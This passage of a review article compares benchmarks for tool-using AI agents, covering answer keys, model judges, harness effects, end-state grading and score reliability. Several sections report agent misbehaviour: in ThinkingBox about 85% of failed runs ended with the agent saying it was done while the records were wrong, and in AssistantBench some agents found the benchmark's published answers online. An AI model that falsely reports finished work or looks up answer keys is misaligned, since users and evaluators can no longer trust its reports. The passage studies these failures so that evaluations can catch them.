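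GPT-5's change in rank is the clearest sign that a τ-bench ranking can mislead. Wrong answer keys and vague instructions caused the change, and replacing the invented airline with a real one would not have fixed the keys. SWE-bench Verified had similar faults even though its tasks came from real projects.

### What invented workplaces offer

The main advantage of an invented workplace is that researchers control the conditions. Barres and colleagues tested agents on telecom tasks in which the agent operated the customer's phone itself, then compared the results with the normal setting, in which it has to guide the customer. Having to guide the customer lowered pass@1 by around 20 percentage points. The comparison separates the difficulty of solving the problem from the difficulty of explaining the solution, which would be hard to do with real callers.

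Simulation also makes it safe to test dangerous actions. If an agent cancels the wrong reservation in τ-bench, no real customer loses a booking, and the tester can restore the database before the next run. On a live service, testers might leave out refunds and deletions, where mistakes do the most harm.

Fixed data also makes a test more repeatable. *T1-Bench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents much as τ-bench does, gives this as a reason for using fixed data and tools that run as ordinary code. By contrast, OSWorld's browser tasks broke when live websites changed. A simulated customer still varies from run to run, so a tester needs to repeat each task even when the database never changes.

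Li and colleagues note that a realistic Gmail inbox, with hundreds of messages from different people, would require every user of the benchmark to register hundreds of Google accounts and reset the inbox before each run. They instead ran open-source email software on their own machines. This is a useful compromise because the software is real but the tester controls the accounts and data.

### Does training on invented tools settle the question?

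Castellani and colleagues tested whether invented tools resemble real ones enough for training on them to help with real services. They used SynthTools, a collection of 73,883 tools and 79,925 tasks that language models generated. The tools have no working code, so a model reads each call and writes the response that the tool would probably give. On 161 calls to tools from another benchmark, ACEBench, these responses matched the output of the real code 94% of the time.

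Castellani and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models of several sizes on examples from these tasks. The models improved on several tool-use benchmarks, including tests with real APIs. Castellani and colleagues conclude that the skills "may transfer to some real environments". They think generated environments suit training, while hand-built ones and those based on real APIs suit evaluation.

Szot and colleagues at Apple studied the question on a larger scale with a generator called SynthAPI. It writes apps as working code, fills their databases and creates a checker for each task. It keeps a task only if the checker rejects the starting database and accepts the database after a reference solution has run, so an agent that does nothing cannot pass.

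They trained 849 models on different mixtures of 458,752 tasks. As the training budget grew, adding new tools and new starting data helped more than adding tasks for the same tools. Adding irrelevant records to the databases also helped more at larger budgets, which supports Li and colleagues' point that cluttered data is itself a challenge. Models trained on SynthAPI scored an average of 30.5 percentage points higher across AppWorld, BFCL and ASTRA-Bench than models trained on an earlier large dataset from Nvidia. AppWorld and the BFCL conversations they used are simulations, so SynthTools provides more direct evidence of transfer to real services.

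Both experiments show that training on invented tools can improve a model. They don't show whether a system that beats another on an invented test will also beat it on real work, which a buyer comparing the two needs to know.

Suppose system A scores 50% on a test with invented tools and 40% on real services, while system B scores 60% on both. The invented test ranks the two systems correctly. A's developer then trains it on invented tools, and its scores rise to 80% and 50%. The training transferred, since A gained ten points on real services, but A now leads B by 20 points on the invented test while still trailing by ten on real services.

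To find out whether rankings transfer, researchers would have to run many systems on both an invented test and comparable real work, then compare the rankings. Barres and colleagues mention a partial precedent in IntellAgent, which generates test conversations automatically from a company's rules. Its scores correlated strongly with τ-bench scores, but that result compares two invented tests, not an invented test with real work.

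## MCP-Atlas: real servers, a model as grader, and the effect of the harness

MCP-Atlas tests agents on 36 real MCP servers instead of invented tools, including servers for Notion, Slack, GitHub and several search engines. Scale AI, which also made SWE-Bench Pro, introduced it in September 2025, and Anthropic has since quoted its scores when releasing new models. Using real servers addresses one objection to simulated workplaces, but an MCP-Atlas score also depends on the language model that grades the answers and the harness that runs the agent. One Claude model's score was 17 points higher after Scale AI changed both in April 2026.

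### How Scale AI built the tasks

Experts spent an average of 4.6 hours writing and checking each of the 1,000 tasks. Scale AI has published 500 and keeps the rest private. Each task is a single request in everyday language that names no server or tool. One asks which of four technology companies had the lowest share price when it went public, and by what percentage that price was below the highest.

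The agent sees only some of the benchmark's 220 tools on each task. Scale AI gives a typical range of 10 to 25, including several distractors that look useful but aren't needed. *MCP-Atlas* reports an average of 15.2 tools per task, of which about four are needed, and 98.6% of tasks require tools from at least two servers. The two sources differ on task length. Scale AI's leaderboard page lists 3 to 6 tool calls per task, but the paper's reference solutions average 9.8 steps.

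Each server runs in a Docker container at a fixed version and restarts between tasks. Databases and file stores start with the same data every time. Many servers still depend on live online services, so agents have to deal with real delays, rate limits and error messages. However, a service can change after Scale AI writes a task for it, which could make the task trivial or impossible.

### Grading one answer claim by claim

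In an example from the leaderboard page, a user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on controls for online advertising. The user also asks which of the company's own advertising campaigns that started between 2015 and 2023 had the highest engagement rate, when it started, and what its locality was.

The agent has 12 tools but needs only three: one to search an archive of research papers, one to search Notion and one to query a Notion database. The other nine are distractors, including other Notion tools, Slack searches and a tool that reads a separate store of saved facts.

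Scale AI splits the correct answer into five claims. A model judge gives each claim 1 if the agent's answer covers it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all:

| Claim | GLM 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's title | 1 | 1 |
| The paper's abstract | 1 | 1 |
| Three campaigns tie at a 15% engagement rate | 0 | 1 |
| The three start dates | 0 | 1 |
| The three localities | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **0.4** | **1.0** |

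An answer passes if its average score, called coverage, is at least 0.75. GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaigns in the store of saved facts, which held only information about a construction company. It told the user it could find no campaign data. GPT-5 queried the Notion database and passed.

GPT-5 presented one campaign as the winner and mentioned the other two in a note at the end. Without that note, it would probably have received 0 for the tie and 0.5 each for the dates and localities. Its coverage would then have been 0.6, and it would have failed.

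The threshold can also be too forgiving. An agent can get one of five claims completely wrong and still pass with a score of 0.8. In this example, an agent that gave three wrong start dates would pass, even though the user had asked for the date.

At a stricter threshold of 0.90, Meta's Muse Spark falls from 82.2% to 71.2%. GPT-5.4 falls from 70.6% to 48.9%, and from seventh to eleventh among the 20 models in the paper. *MCP-Atlas* cites a rank correlation of 0.965 to show that the choice of threshold hardly affects the ranking, but that figure compares the rankings at 0.75 and at the looser threshold of 0.50.

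### What the judge misses

Grading only the answer lets the agent use different tools from the reference solution or call them in a different order, which avoids the needless strictness of BFCL's answer keys. The judge's instructions also allow values within 5% of the correct one and percentages within one point, so an engagement rate of 14% would count as correct in the example.

Scale AI had three models judge every answer. Averaged over the 20 models, the pass rate was 65.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as judge, 63.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 62.3% with GPT-5.4. Individual models' scores varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with the Gemini judge and fifth with the Claude judge, so there is no sign here of a judge favouring its own company's model.

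Even if two judges each pass 75% of the tasks, they may not pass the same ones, and they could also make the same mistakes. In Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit, human experts disagreed with about one in seven of MCP-Atlas's verdicts.

A more basic limitation is that pass or fail depends only on the final answer. An agent that overwrites a file or posts to the wrong Slack channel on its way to the right answer still passes. This also makes the method a poor fit for tasks whose purpose is to change something. Benchmarks such as MCPMark grade those tasks by checking the end state.

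The private tasks provide a check on contamination. Most models score higher on the public half, and GPT-5.4 has the largest gap, with 75.4% on the public tasks and 65.8% on the private ones. Scale AI split the tasks at random, so the public half may be easier by chance. That would raise every model's public score, but it doesn't readily explain why the gap averages 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 3.8 for open-source ones. With only six OpenAI models and three open-source ones in the comparison, Scale AI reasonably treats the gaps as a reason to investigate, not proof of contamination.

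### MCP-Bench and its judge

*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge a larger role. It has 104 tasks on 28 live servers with 250 tools. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the tasks, and people then inspected them. Each task comes with ten distractor servers, which add more than 100 irrelevant tools, so finding the right tool is probably harder than in MCP-Atlas.

The judge, also o4-mini by default, receives the agent's answer and a summary of the tool calls that led to it. It scores the run from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as whether the agent fulfilled the task, backed its statements with evidence and chose suitable tools. To reduce the effect of the criteria's order, the judge grades each run five times with the order shuffled, and the final score uses the average.

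This judge has access to the tool calls, so it can detect a poor process behind a good answer, but it also applies criteria that a user may not care about. GPT-5, the best of the 20 models tested, scored 0.68 for fulfilling the task and 0.34 for efficiency and running calls in parallel.

The overall score also includes automatic checks of whether the agent used real tool names, supplied valid arguments and received results without errors. The published results fit a formula in which these checks count for a quarter:

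overall score = 0.25 × automatic checks + 0.75 × judge's marks

This gives 0.25 × 0.995 + 0.75 × 0.668 = 0.75 for GPT-5 and 0.25 × 0.921 + 0.75 × 0.263 = 0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B. The small model gets more than half its score from writing valid calls, which nearly every model can do. The gap between the two models is therefore smaller in the overall scores than in the judge's marks.

A model that both writes and grades the tasks may favour models like itself. OpenAI's models took the top three places, but GPT-5 and o3 were among the strongest models available, so the ranking is not evidence of bias.

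Gemini 2.5 Pro performed very differently on MCP-Bench and MCP-Atlas. It came fourth on MCP-Bench with 0.690, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with 0.681. In the MCP-Atlas results that Scale AI published before changing the harness, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 8.8% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 35.6%. Gemini's average coverage was also much lower than Claude's, so the pass threshold can't explain the gap.

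The harnesses may explain some of it. MCP-Bench's harness asks the model to plan its tool calls in every round. Scale AI gave models the request and the tools without further instructions. In its early breakdown of failures, the most common problem was that a model called no tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have needed the prompting, but neither team tested this.

### The April 2026 change to MCP-Atlas

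Scale AI made three changes to MCP-Atlas in April 2026 and then rescored every model on the leaderboard:

- **A stronger judge.** Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview appears to have replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- **Retries.** The harness now tries again after a temporary tool error.
- **A different limit.** An agent could previously take 20 turns and can now make 100 tool calls. The old limit penalised models that call one tool per turn, while a model that called five at once could fit 100 calls into the same 20 turns.

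Four models have published scores from before and after the change:

| Model | Before | After | Change in points | Same reasoning setting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.5% | 76.8% | +17.3 | Yes, maximum effort |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54.1% | 70.3% | +16.2 | Earlier setting not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.8% | 59.5% | +15.7 | Earlier setting not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.3% | 69.8% | +7.5 | Earlier setting not stated |

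Some of Claude Opus 4.5's 7.5-point rise could come from a different reasoning setting, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Scale AI used high effort and a thinking budget of 10,000 tokens in the later run, but its earlier table doesn't list the setting.

Claude Opus 4.6 allows a fairer comparison. Anthropic reported 59.5% at maximum effort in February 2026, and Scale AI's later result also used maximum effort. Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.5 in the same document matches Scale AI's, so the two companies presumably used the same version of the test. When it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic updated Opus 4.6's score and attributed the change to Scale AI's revised grading.

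The new judge probably does not account for all 17 points, since the three judges compared later differed by less than five points on every model. But the old judge was not one of those three and may have been much stricter. Scale AI could isolate the judge's effect by having the new judge grade the old answers. Measuring the effects of the retries and the new limit would require new runs.

The April change also altered the order of the models. Opus 4.5 had been 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort and is now 7.0 points behind it. Opus 4.5 had also led Gemini 3 Pro by 8.2 points, but the two are now effectively tied, with Gemini 3 Pro half a point ahead.

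### A crowded top

By October 2026, the best scores were close together:

| Model | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% | ±1.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | ±2.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | ±2.10 |
| Qwen3.8 | 84.5% | ±2.25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.2% | ±2.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% | ±2.30 |

Scale AI ranks one model above another only if their margins do not overlap, so the first five models in the table share first place. The lower end of Muse Spark 1.1's range, 86.15%, is just below the upper end of GLM 5.3's.

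Two models can differ in ability even when their margins of error overlap. Every model attempts the same 1,000 tasks, so comparing them task by task could reveal smaller differences. Muse Spark 1.1 passed 23 more tasks than Claude Opus 5. That difference would be unlikely to be chance if Muse Spark passed 61 tasks that Opus failed and Opus passed 38 that Muse Spark failed, but it could easily be chance if the figures were 112 and 89. Publishing each model's result on every task would let readers check this.

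In another way, the margins are too narrow. Scale AI calculates them by repeatedly resampling the 1,000 tasks, so they show how much a score might change with a different set of similar tasks. They leave out the effects of the judge and the harness, and the choice of judge alone can move a score by more than the gap between first and third place.

The best model now fails only 12% of the tasks. Some of those failures may be grading errors, given how often experts disagreed with the verdicts in the audit. Scale AI also acknowledges that some claims follow from only one reading of an ambiguous request, so even a perfect agent might not reach 100%. The benchmark still separates strong models from weak ones, since Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 40.2%, but it is becoming a poor way to choose among the leaders.

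### Why models fail MCP-Atlas tasks

Scale AI had a language model diagnose about 6,900 failures by the 20 models in the paper. It compared each failed run with the reference solution and picked one main cause:

| Main cause | Kind of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped too early | Reasoning | 18.7% |
| Misunderstood the task | Reasoning | 15.1% |
| Combined results wrongly | Reasoning | 12.0% |
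| Called no tool | Tool use | 10.5% |
| Did not recover from a tool error | Tool use | 10.3% |
| Chose the wrong tool | Tool use | 9.0% |
| Misread a tool's result | Reasoning | 7.6% |
| Supplied wrong arguments | Tool use | 6.9% |
| Made up a fact | Reasoning | 4.1% |
| Made a logical error | Reasoning | 4.1% |
| Ignored a stated condition | Reasoning | 1.7% |

Reasoning accounts for 63.3% of the failures and tool use for 36.7%. In Scale AI's older breakdown, tool use caused about 48% to 69% of each model's failures. Models have probably become better at calling tools, but the harness and the failure categories also changed.

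The averages hide large differences between models. OpenAI's o3 Pro called no tool at all in 40.1% of its failures. Claude Opus 4.6 more often stopped before finishing, which caused about 84 of its 232 failures. Opus 4.7 stopped early only about eight times, but failures from combining results wrongly rose from about 20 to 52. It failed only 23 fewer tasks overall, so fixing the early stopping mostly exposed other weaknesses.

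Every failure category describes a mistake by the agent, although a badly designed server can contribute. In one example of wrong arguments, an agent queries a database for a column called `revenue` when the name is `Revenue_USD`. A tool description or an error message that listed the column names might have prevented the failure.

### Harness effects on other benchmarks

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), from the Princeton project that removed τ-bench's faulty airline tasks, provides broader evidence about harnesses. It reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, science, web browsing and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total.

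They tested a general-purpose harness on three of the benchmarks, and on two of these they could compare it with a harness designed for that benchmark. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. But the general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

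The better harness sometimes depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, which tests how well agents use websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Testing with only one of these harnesses would have favored one company's models.

Higher reasoning settings did not reliably improve accuracy either. In 21 of 36 comparisons, they left it the same or lowered it. On the old version of MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.6 similarly scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at maximum effort, although a gap that small could be chance.

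Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search the run logs for problems that the scores did not show. The harness supplied with τ-bench included actual test tasks among its examples, so they discarded its results after paying for the runs. On AssistantBench, another web test, the benchmark's instructions were to leave the answer blank if the agent could not find it, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models explained why they had no answer, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

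In eight AssistantBench runs, agents found the correct answers online, either in the benchmark's published data or in a research paper. The same could happen on MCP-Atlas, because the answers to its public tasks are online and many tasks give the agent a search tool. Grading only the final answer would not reveal this. Other agents took actions that would be serious mistakes in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card.

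Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used a larger set of results from this leaderboard, together with Harbor-Index, to ask what a ranking can reliably show. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ranking reflects only lasting differences between the things it compares. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, the formula is

reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + R/(t × h))

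M is the variation due to lasting differences between models. T is the variation from models being better suited to particular tasks, H is the corresponding variation for harnesses, and R is the remaining noise. The benchmark has t tasks and h harnesses.

Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain t but does not change H/h. If M and H are equal, a test with one harness cannot have a reliability above 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, no matter how many tasks it has. Using four harnesses raises the limit to 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8.

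In the real data, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular harness. For rankings of models alone, it was between 0.148 and 0.841. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097.

None of the Princeton benchmarks was built around MCP servers, and each had only two or three harnesses, so the estimates of H are uncertain. Still, MCP-Atlas's 1,000 tasks probably rank models well in Scale AI's harness, which varies slightly because it uses each company's own format for tool calls. They cannot show whether the ranking would be the same in Claude Code or Codex. Testing the models in a second harness would help a buyer judge that more than adding another thousand tasks would.

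### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows an extreme harness effect on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules. The test does not involve MCP, but the model has to act repeatedly and learn from the results, as a tool-using agent does. At launch, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% and described it as reaching the test's ceiling. The organisation that runs the test published that score alongside another of 62.7%.

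According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the lower score comes from its standard harness, in which the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The higher score comes from a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores use different reasoning settings, but the gap is just as striking when the setting is the same:

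| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A researcher using the standard harness would conclude that the reasoning setting matters a great deal, but it hardly matters with the other harness. The standard harness also cost more at every setting, so a smaller budget doesn't explain its lower scores.

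The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. The second harness preserved reasoning that the model itself had produced, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that it helped solve the games in any other way.

ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result, clearly labeled. The standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same simple interface. The other score is more useful to developers who want to know what Astra can do with OpenAI's own memory features.

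## MCPMark, Toolathlon and ThinkingBox: grading the state an agent leaves behind

MCP-Atlas grades an agent's final answer, so an agent that overwrites the wrong file along the way can still pass. MCPMark, Toolathlon and ThinkingBox instead grade the state the agent leaves behind. This requires preparing starting data and a check for every task, which limits how many servers such a benchmark can cover.

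### How an MCPMark task works

*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 127 tasks for five MCP servers. Thirty are for a file system, 28 for the notes and database service Notion, 25 for the browser automation tool Playwright, 23 for GitHub and 21 for the database PostgreSQL. Each task starts from one of 38 prepared states, such as a Notion template or a code repository with a realistic history.

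One file-system task starts with a folder of everyday files. The agent has to extract the contact details from them, write these to a CSV file (a table stored as plain text) and write an answer in a separate file. A script then checks the contents of both files. Claude Sonnet 4 passed. Gemini 2.5 Pro created the files, which would have been enough for a script that only checked whether they existed, but it failed because it filled them in incorrectly.

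After the check, the software restores the folder so that the next run starts from the same state. The harness is deliberately simple and limits each run to 100 turns and one hour.

An expert and an AI agent wrote most tasks together. They explored the starting state, then the agent proposed a task and drafted a script to grade the result. The expert completed the task with help from a second agent, then deliberately altered the result to test whether the script could distinguish correct results from incorrect ones. The finished instructions average 289 words and the scripts 210 lines of code. Wu and colleagues also rechecked every task that no model had solved.

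### What pass@1 and pass^4 show together

In the first tests, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored highest, with 52.56% at pass@1 and 33.86% at pass^4, the share of tasks it solved in all four runs. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 28.15% and 12.60%. Models averaged 16.2 turns per task. These models are well out of date, but GPT-5's two scores show that an agent's success rate can vary widely from task to task.

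If GPT-5 had the same 52.56% chance on every task, its pass^4 would be 0.5256⁴, or about 7.6%. The real figure is more than four times as high, so its successes must be concentrated in some of the tasks. Its pass@4 of 68.50%, the share it solved at least once, makes it possible to work out the full split:

| Result over four runs | Expected if all tasks were equally hard | GPT-5's actual result |
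|---|---|---|
| Passed all four | 10 tasks | 43 tasks |
| Passed one to three | 111 tasks | 44 tasks |
| Failed all four | 6 tasks | 40 tasks |

A company could use this pattern by giving the agent only the kinds of work it reliably gets right, but four runs are too few to identify that work with confidence. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time has a 66% chance of passing it four times in a row, so it is probably less reliable on some of the 43 tasks than four runs suggest. On PostgreSQL, GPT-5 solved all 21 tasks at least once but only 10 of them every time.

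Most failed runs ended normally, without a crash, a malformed call or an exhausted limit. For GPT-5 at high effort, more than 80% of failures were of this kind. The agent finished but left the files or records in the wrong state.

### Toolathlon's realistic data and vague requests

Toolathlon, short for Tool Decathlon, has 108 tasks across 32 applications with 604 tools. The applications range from Google Calendar to Kubernetes, which manages groups of servers. In one task, the agent grades Python homework that students have emailed. It must download and run each program, then enter a score of 10 or 0 in Canvas, a course management system. Some students submitted more than once, and only the latest version counts.

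The task is only difficult in this way if the inbox and the course contain realistic data. If each student had sent only one email, an agent that ignored the instruction about repeat submissions would still get every score right. Li, Zhao and colleagues prepared starting data for 67% of the tasks, including Canvas courses with dozens of students.

Toolathlon's requests are also vague on purpose. In one task, the user asks the agent to update the candidate information on an HR page in Notion from a set of résumés, with special handling for anyone who applied for a position that is no longer open. The request doesn't specify the format for the entries or where open positions are listed, so the agent has to work out the format from existing entries and search Notion for the status of each job. MCPMark's longer instructions often spell out such steps, so they test planning less.

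The harness gives the agent only the servers a task needs, always fewer than ten, but includes all of their tools. Each task runs in its own container, and a script then checks the result. Some scripts compare the result with a stored copy of the correct state. Others look up the correct answer at the time of the test, for example in a task about NVIDIA's current shareholders, so that an agent isn't marked wrong because the facts have changed since the task was written. With ten tasks running at once, a full test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about 70 minutes.

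That model had the best score in the first tests, 38.6%. GPT-5.4 scored 54.6% on the leaderboard kept by Li, Zhao and colleagues in March 2026. LLM Stats, a website that collects scores published by developers, now ranks Claude Opus 4.8 first among 20 models, with 59.9%. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 is about six tasks, which could easily be chance, and the developers may have used different harnesses.

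EvalScope's *Toolathlon Official Service Wrapper* can send a test to a public service or to a self-hosted copy, which saves some of the work of setting up 32 applications. It also includes a separate task list, Toolathlon-Verified, whose scores may not be comparable with scores on the original 108 tasks.

Most of the tools come from MCP servers, but an agent with the right passwords could do the tasks through a command line or the applications' own screens. The grading scripts would still work, because they check the state of the applications rather than the agent's tool calls. Researchers could therefore use end-state grading to compare an MCP server with another way of doing the same job.

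### How ThinkingBox isolates and checks a run

Microsoft released ThinkingBox in August 2026. Like τ-bench, it has a simulated user and a written company policy, but it provides its tools through MCP servers. Its 507 tasks are set at five invented companies: a shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank's internal help desk and a consulting firm. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) modelled the tasks on confidential support cases but invented all the people and records.

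Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a task in which a hotel guest wants a quiet room. The booking starts with an empty list of special requests, and a support ticket is open. The simulated guest leaves the booking number and the details out of the first message and gives them only if the agent asks. The agent should then find the booking, add the request for a room away from elevators and ice machines, and mark the ticket as solved with the correct resolution.

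Before each attempt, a program called the Session Proxy starts fresh copies of the MCP servers and loads the same records into them, so several attempts can run at once without one agent's changes affecting another's. The proxy does this setup through a reserved tool that the agent can't see. A second hidden tool reports what changed, and a third shuts everything down.

A program grades the attempt by comparing a hash of the final database with the hash of the correct one. A hash is a short code that changes if any of the contents change, so an agent fails if it leaves the list of requests empty or adds the request to two bookings.

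The hotel can't promise a quiet room, so the agent must also tell the guest that the request depends on availability. There are many ways to say this, and a model judge answers a single yes-or-no question about it. Only 30 of the 507 tasks have such a question. Grading for the other 477 depends entirely on the database.

### Scores over twenty runs

Li, Ko and colleagues ran every task 20 times with each model, or 10,140 runs per model. The simulated user's wording varied slightly between runs, so the test measures whether an agent can succeed despite both that variation and its own randomness.

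| Model | pass@1 | Passed all 20 runs | Passed some runs | Failed all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 tasks (47.5%) | 160 tasks | 106 tasks |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 tasks (25.2%) | 334 tasks | 45 tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 tasks (16.2%) | 358 tasks | 67 tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 tasks (45.6%) | 129 tasks | 147 tasks |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 tasks (13.4%) | 408 tasks | 31 tasks |
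| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 tasks (7.5%) | 415 tasks | 54 tasks |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are one point apart at pass@1, but Astra passed all 20 runs on more than three times as many tasks. Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, the most of any model. But for refunds or access rights, where a mistake takes effect immediately, Astra would be the better choice on the tasks it can do.

The paper's pass^20 scores are higher than the shares in the table for most models, because Li, Ko and colleagues raised each task's success rate to the twentieth power. GPT-5.4 scores 30.6% by that method.

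A model can also be consistently wrong. Astra failed 147 tasks in all 20 runs. Kimi K3 passed 116 or more of them at least once, so most of these tasks can be passed. Astra may have lacked some ability, or it may have misread a policy the same way each time. It may also have read an ambiguous policy differently from the person who wrote the answer key, in which case the grader would be at fault. Human experts would have to review the runs to tell which.

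The simulated user could also cause some failures. Two AI judges checked 19,390 of its replies and flagged 6.3% for claims that the available facts did not support. Human reviewers agreed with the judges on only about half of a sample of flagged replies, so the true rate may be lower. The flagged share ranged from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% with GPT-5.2, so some agents may have had a less reliable simulated user than others.

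Scores may also depend on how testers count software errors, such as a failed connection to a model. The paper counts these as failed attempts, while OpenEnv, a framework with its own version of the benchmark, reports them separately. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37.9% in Microsoft's article and 32.1% in the paper's main results. With so many runs, chance would rarely move the score by more than a point or two, so the setup or the counting probably changed.

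### Agents that finished when the records were wrong

Li, Ko and colleagues then asked how many failures a less thorough grader would have missed. They took 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and applied three simpler tests to them:

| What the simpler test requires | Failed runs that would pass |
|---|---|
| The agent signs off as done and asks no question | 84.9% |
| It also made a call that changes data | 80.9% |
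| Its last tool result also contained no explicit error | 67.2% |

In nearly 85% of failed runs, then, the agent reported that it had finished. These runs make up more than half of all 121,680 runs. The 85% figure is not quite the rate of false claims, because it would also count an agent that correctly explained that it couldn't help. But most of these agents had changed data, so a user would often have had reason to think the work was done.

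The database comparison also shows how runs failed. Of the failed runs, 78% had an incorrect value in some field, 43% had an unwanted extra change and 25% lacked a required change. Many had more than one of these faults.

In one failed run, a bank employee with read-only access to an administration program asked for permission to make changes. Under the policy, the agent had to treat a different level of access as a new request. The agent checked the employee's role and current access, then tried to grant the new level directly. The tool returned an error message that the employee "already has access to this application", and the agent didn't recover.

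The agent had read the policy and should have followed it. But the message was also unhelpful, because it didn't mention that the employee's existing access was at a lower level or suggest what to do next. Li, Ko and colleagues classified an average of 80% of each model's failures as tool errors, failed conditions or unsuccessful lookups that the agent did not recover from. They assigned this category before any others, so some of those runs may have had other faults that mattered more.

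### What end-state checks can miss

A script may reject a correct result that its author did not expect. In the quiet-room task, the expected entry is "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines". A hotel worker would understand "Quiet room, far from elevators and ice machines" just as well, but an exact comparison of the databases would presumably reject it unless the policy or the tool fixed the wording. Vaghasiya and colleagues found the same fault in BFCL.

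ThinkingBox partly avoids the problem by leaving out tasks with more than one defensible outcome. This makes the grading fairer but excludes choices that often come up in real support work. MCPMark reduces the risk with detailed instructions that specify exactly what result the script requires. The problem is hardest to avoid in Toolathlon, because its requests are vague but its scripts still need one correct result. For example, if the existing entries in the HR database used two date formats, a script that accepted only one would be unfair.

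A script that checks only for the required result will miss unwanted side effects, such as the deletion of an unrelated file. MCPMark's scripts check the requirements of each task, so how well they catch such damage depends on what their writers thought to check. ThinkingBox compares the entire database, so it catches any lasting change. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for business software, also compares the full state before and after a run, so a tester can require everything outside the task to stay the same.

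Even a full comparison of the records misses actions that don't change them, such as carelessly opening another customer's file. To catch these, a tester has to check the tool calls as well, and ThinkingBox allows a task to require or forbid particular calls. But the more calls a test requires, the more likely it is to reject a good solution that uses different ones.

End-state grading is weakest when a task's product is an answer. In 477 of ThinkingBox's tasks, an agent could make the right change, tell the customer something false and still pass. MCPMark's contacts task avoids this problem by having the agent write its answer to a file. That works for a name or a number, but a research summary would be hard to grade with a script because it can be correct in many forms. MCP-Atlas's method of checking an answer claim by claim suits such tasks better, despite its judge's errors.

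### Labour and the choice of servers

Each MCPMark task took an expert three to five hours to create, even with help from AI agents. At that rate, the 127 tasks took 381 to 635 hours. Wu and colleagues say this process is hard to scale and suggest automating part of it.

The hours per task don't fully explain why MCPMark has only five servers, since MCP-Atlas took a similar 4.6 hours per task and covers 36. MCP-Atlas tasks need only a correct answer, while each new server in MCPMark needs realistic starting data, a way to restore it and a way for scripts to read the result. MCPMark reuses each starting state for an average of more than three tasks, which reduces the setup work per task but also makes the tasks less varied.

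With so few servers, the choice of one can decide a comparison between models. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 nearly tied on MCPMark, at 31.7% and 29.9%, but Grok 4 solved only 2.7% of the Notion tasks, while Claude solved 35.7%. Without Notion, Grok 4 would lead by 39.9% to 28.3%. Wu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.1 only once, so its scores are less certain, but the difference on Notion is too large to be mostly chance. A company that doesn't use Notion would learn little from the overall scores.

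Toolathlon covers more software, but Li, Zhao and colleagues had to write or repair many of the servers. Its 108 tasks are also spread across 32 applications, so the results are weak evidence about any one application.

ThinkingBox has the most tasks because Microsoft controls its servers and the data behind them. But people don't use these servers at work, and the databases are small. The insurer's database has only 72 rows in 14 tables, so an agent faces far less clutter than it would at a real company. ThinkingBox-Bench therefore shares one of τ-bench's main weaknesses, even though its tools use MCP.

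To work with ThinkingBox, real servers would need hidden tools for loading records, reporting changes and shutting down, because the Session Proxy relies on them. A developer who added these tools to a server would make it much easier to test, and others could then write tasks for it without building their own way to reset it.

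## DynamicMCPBench and MCPEvol-Bench: tests on servers that change

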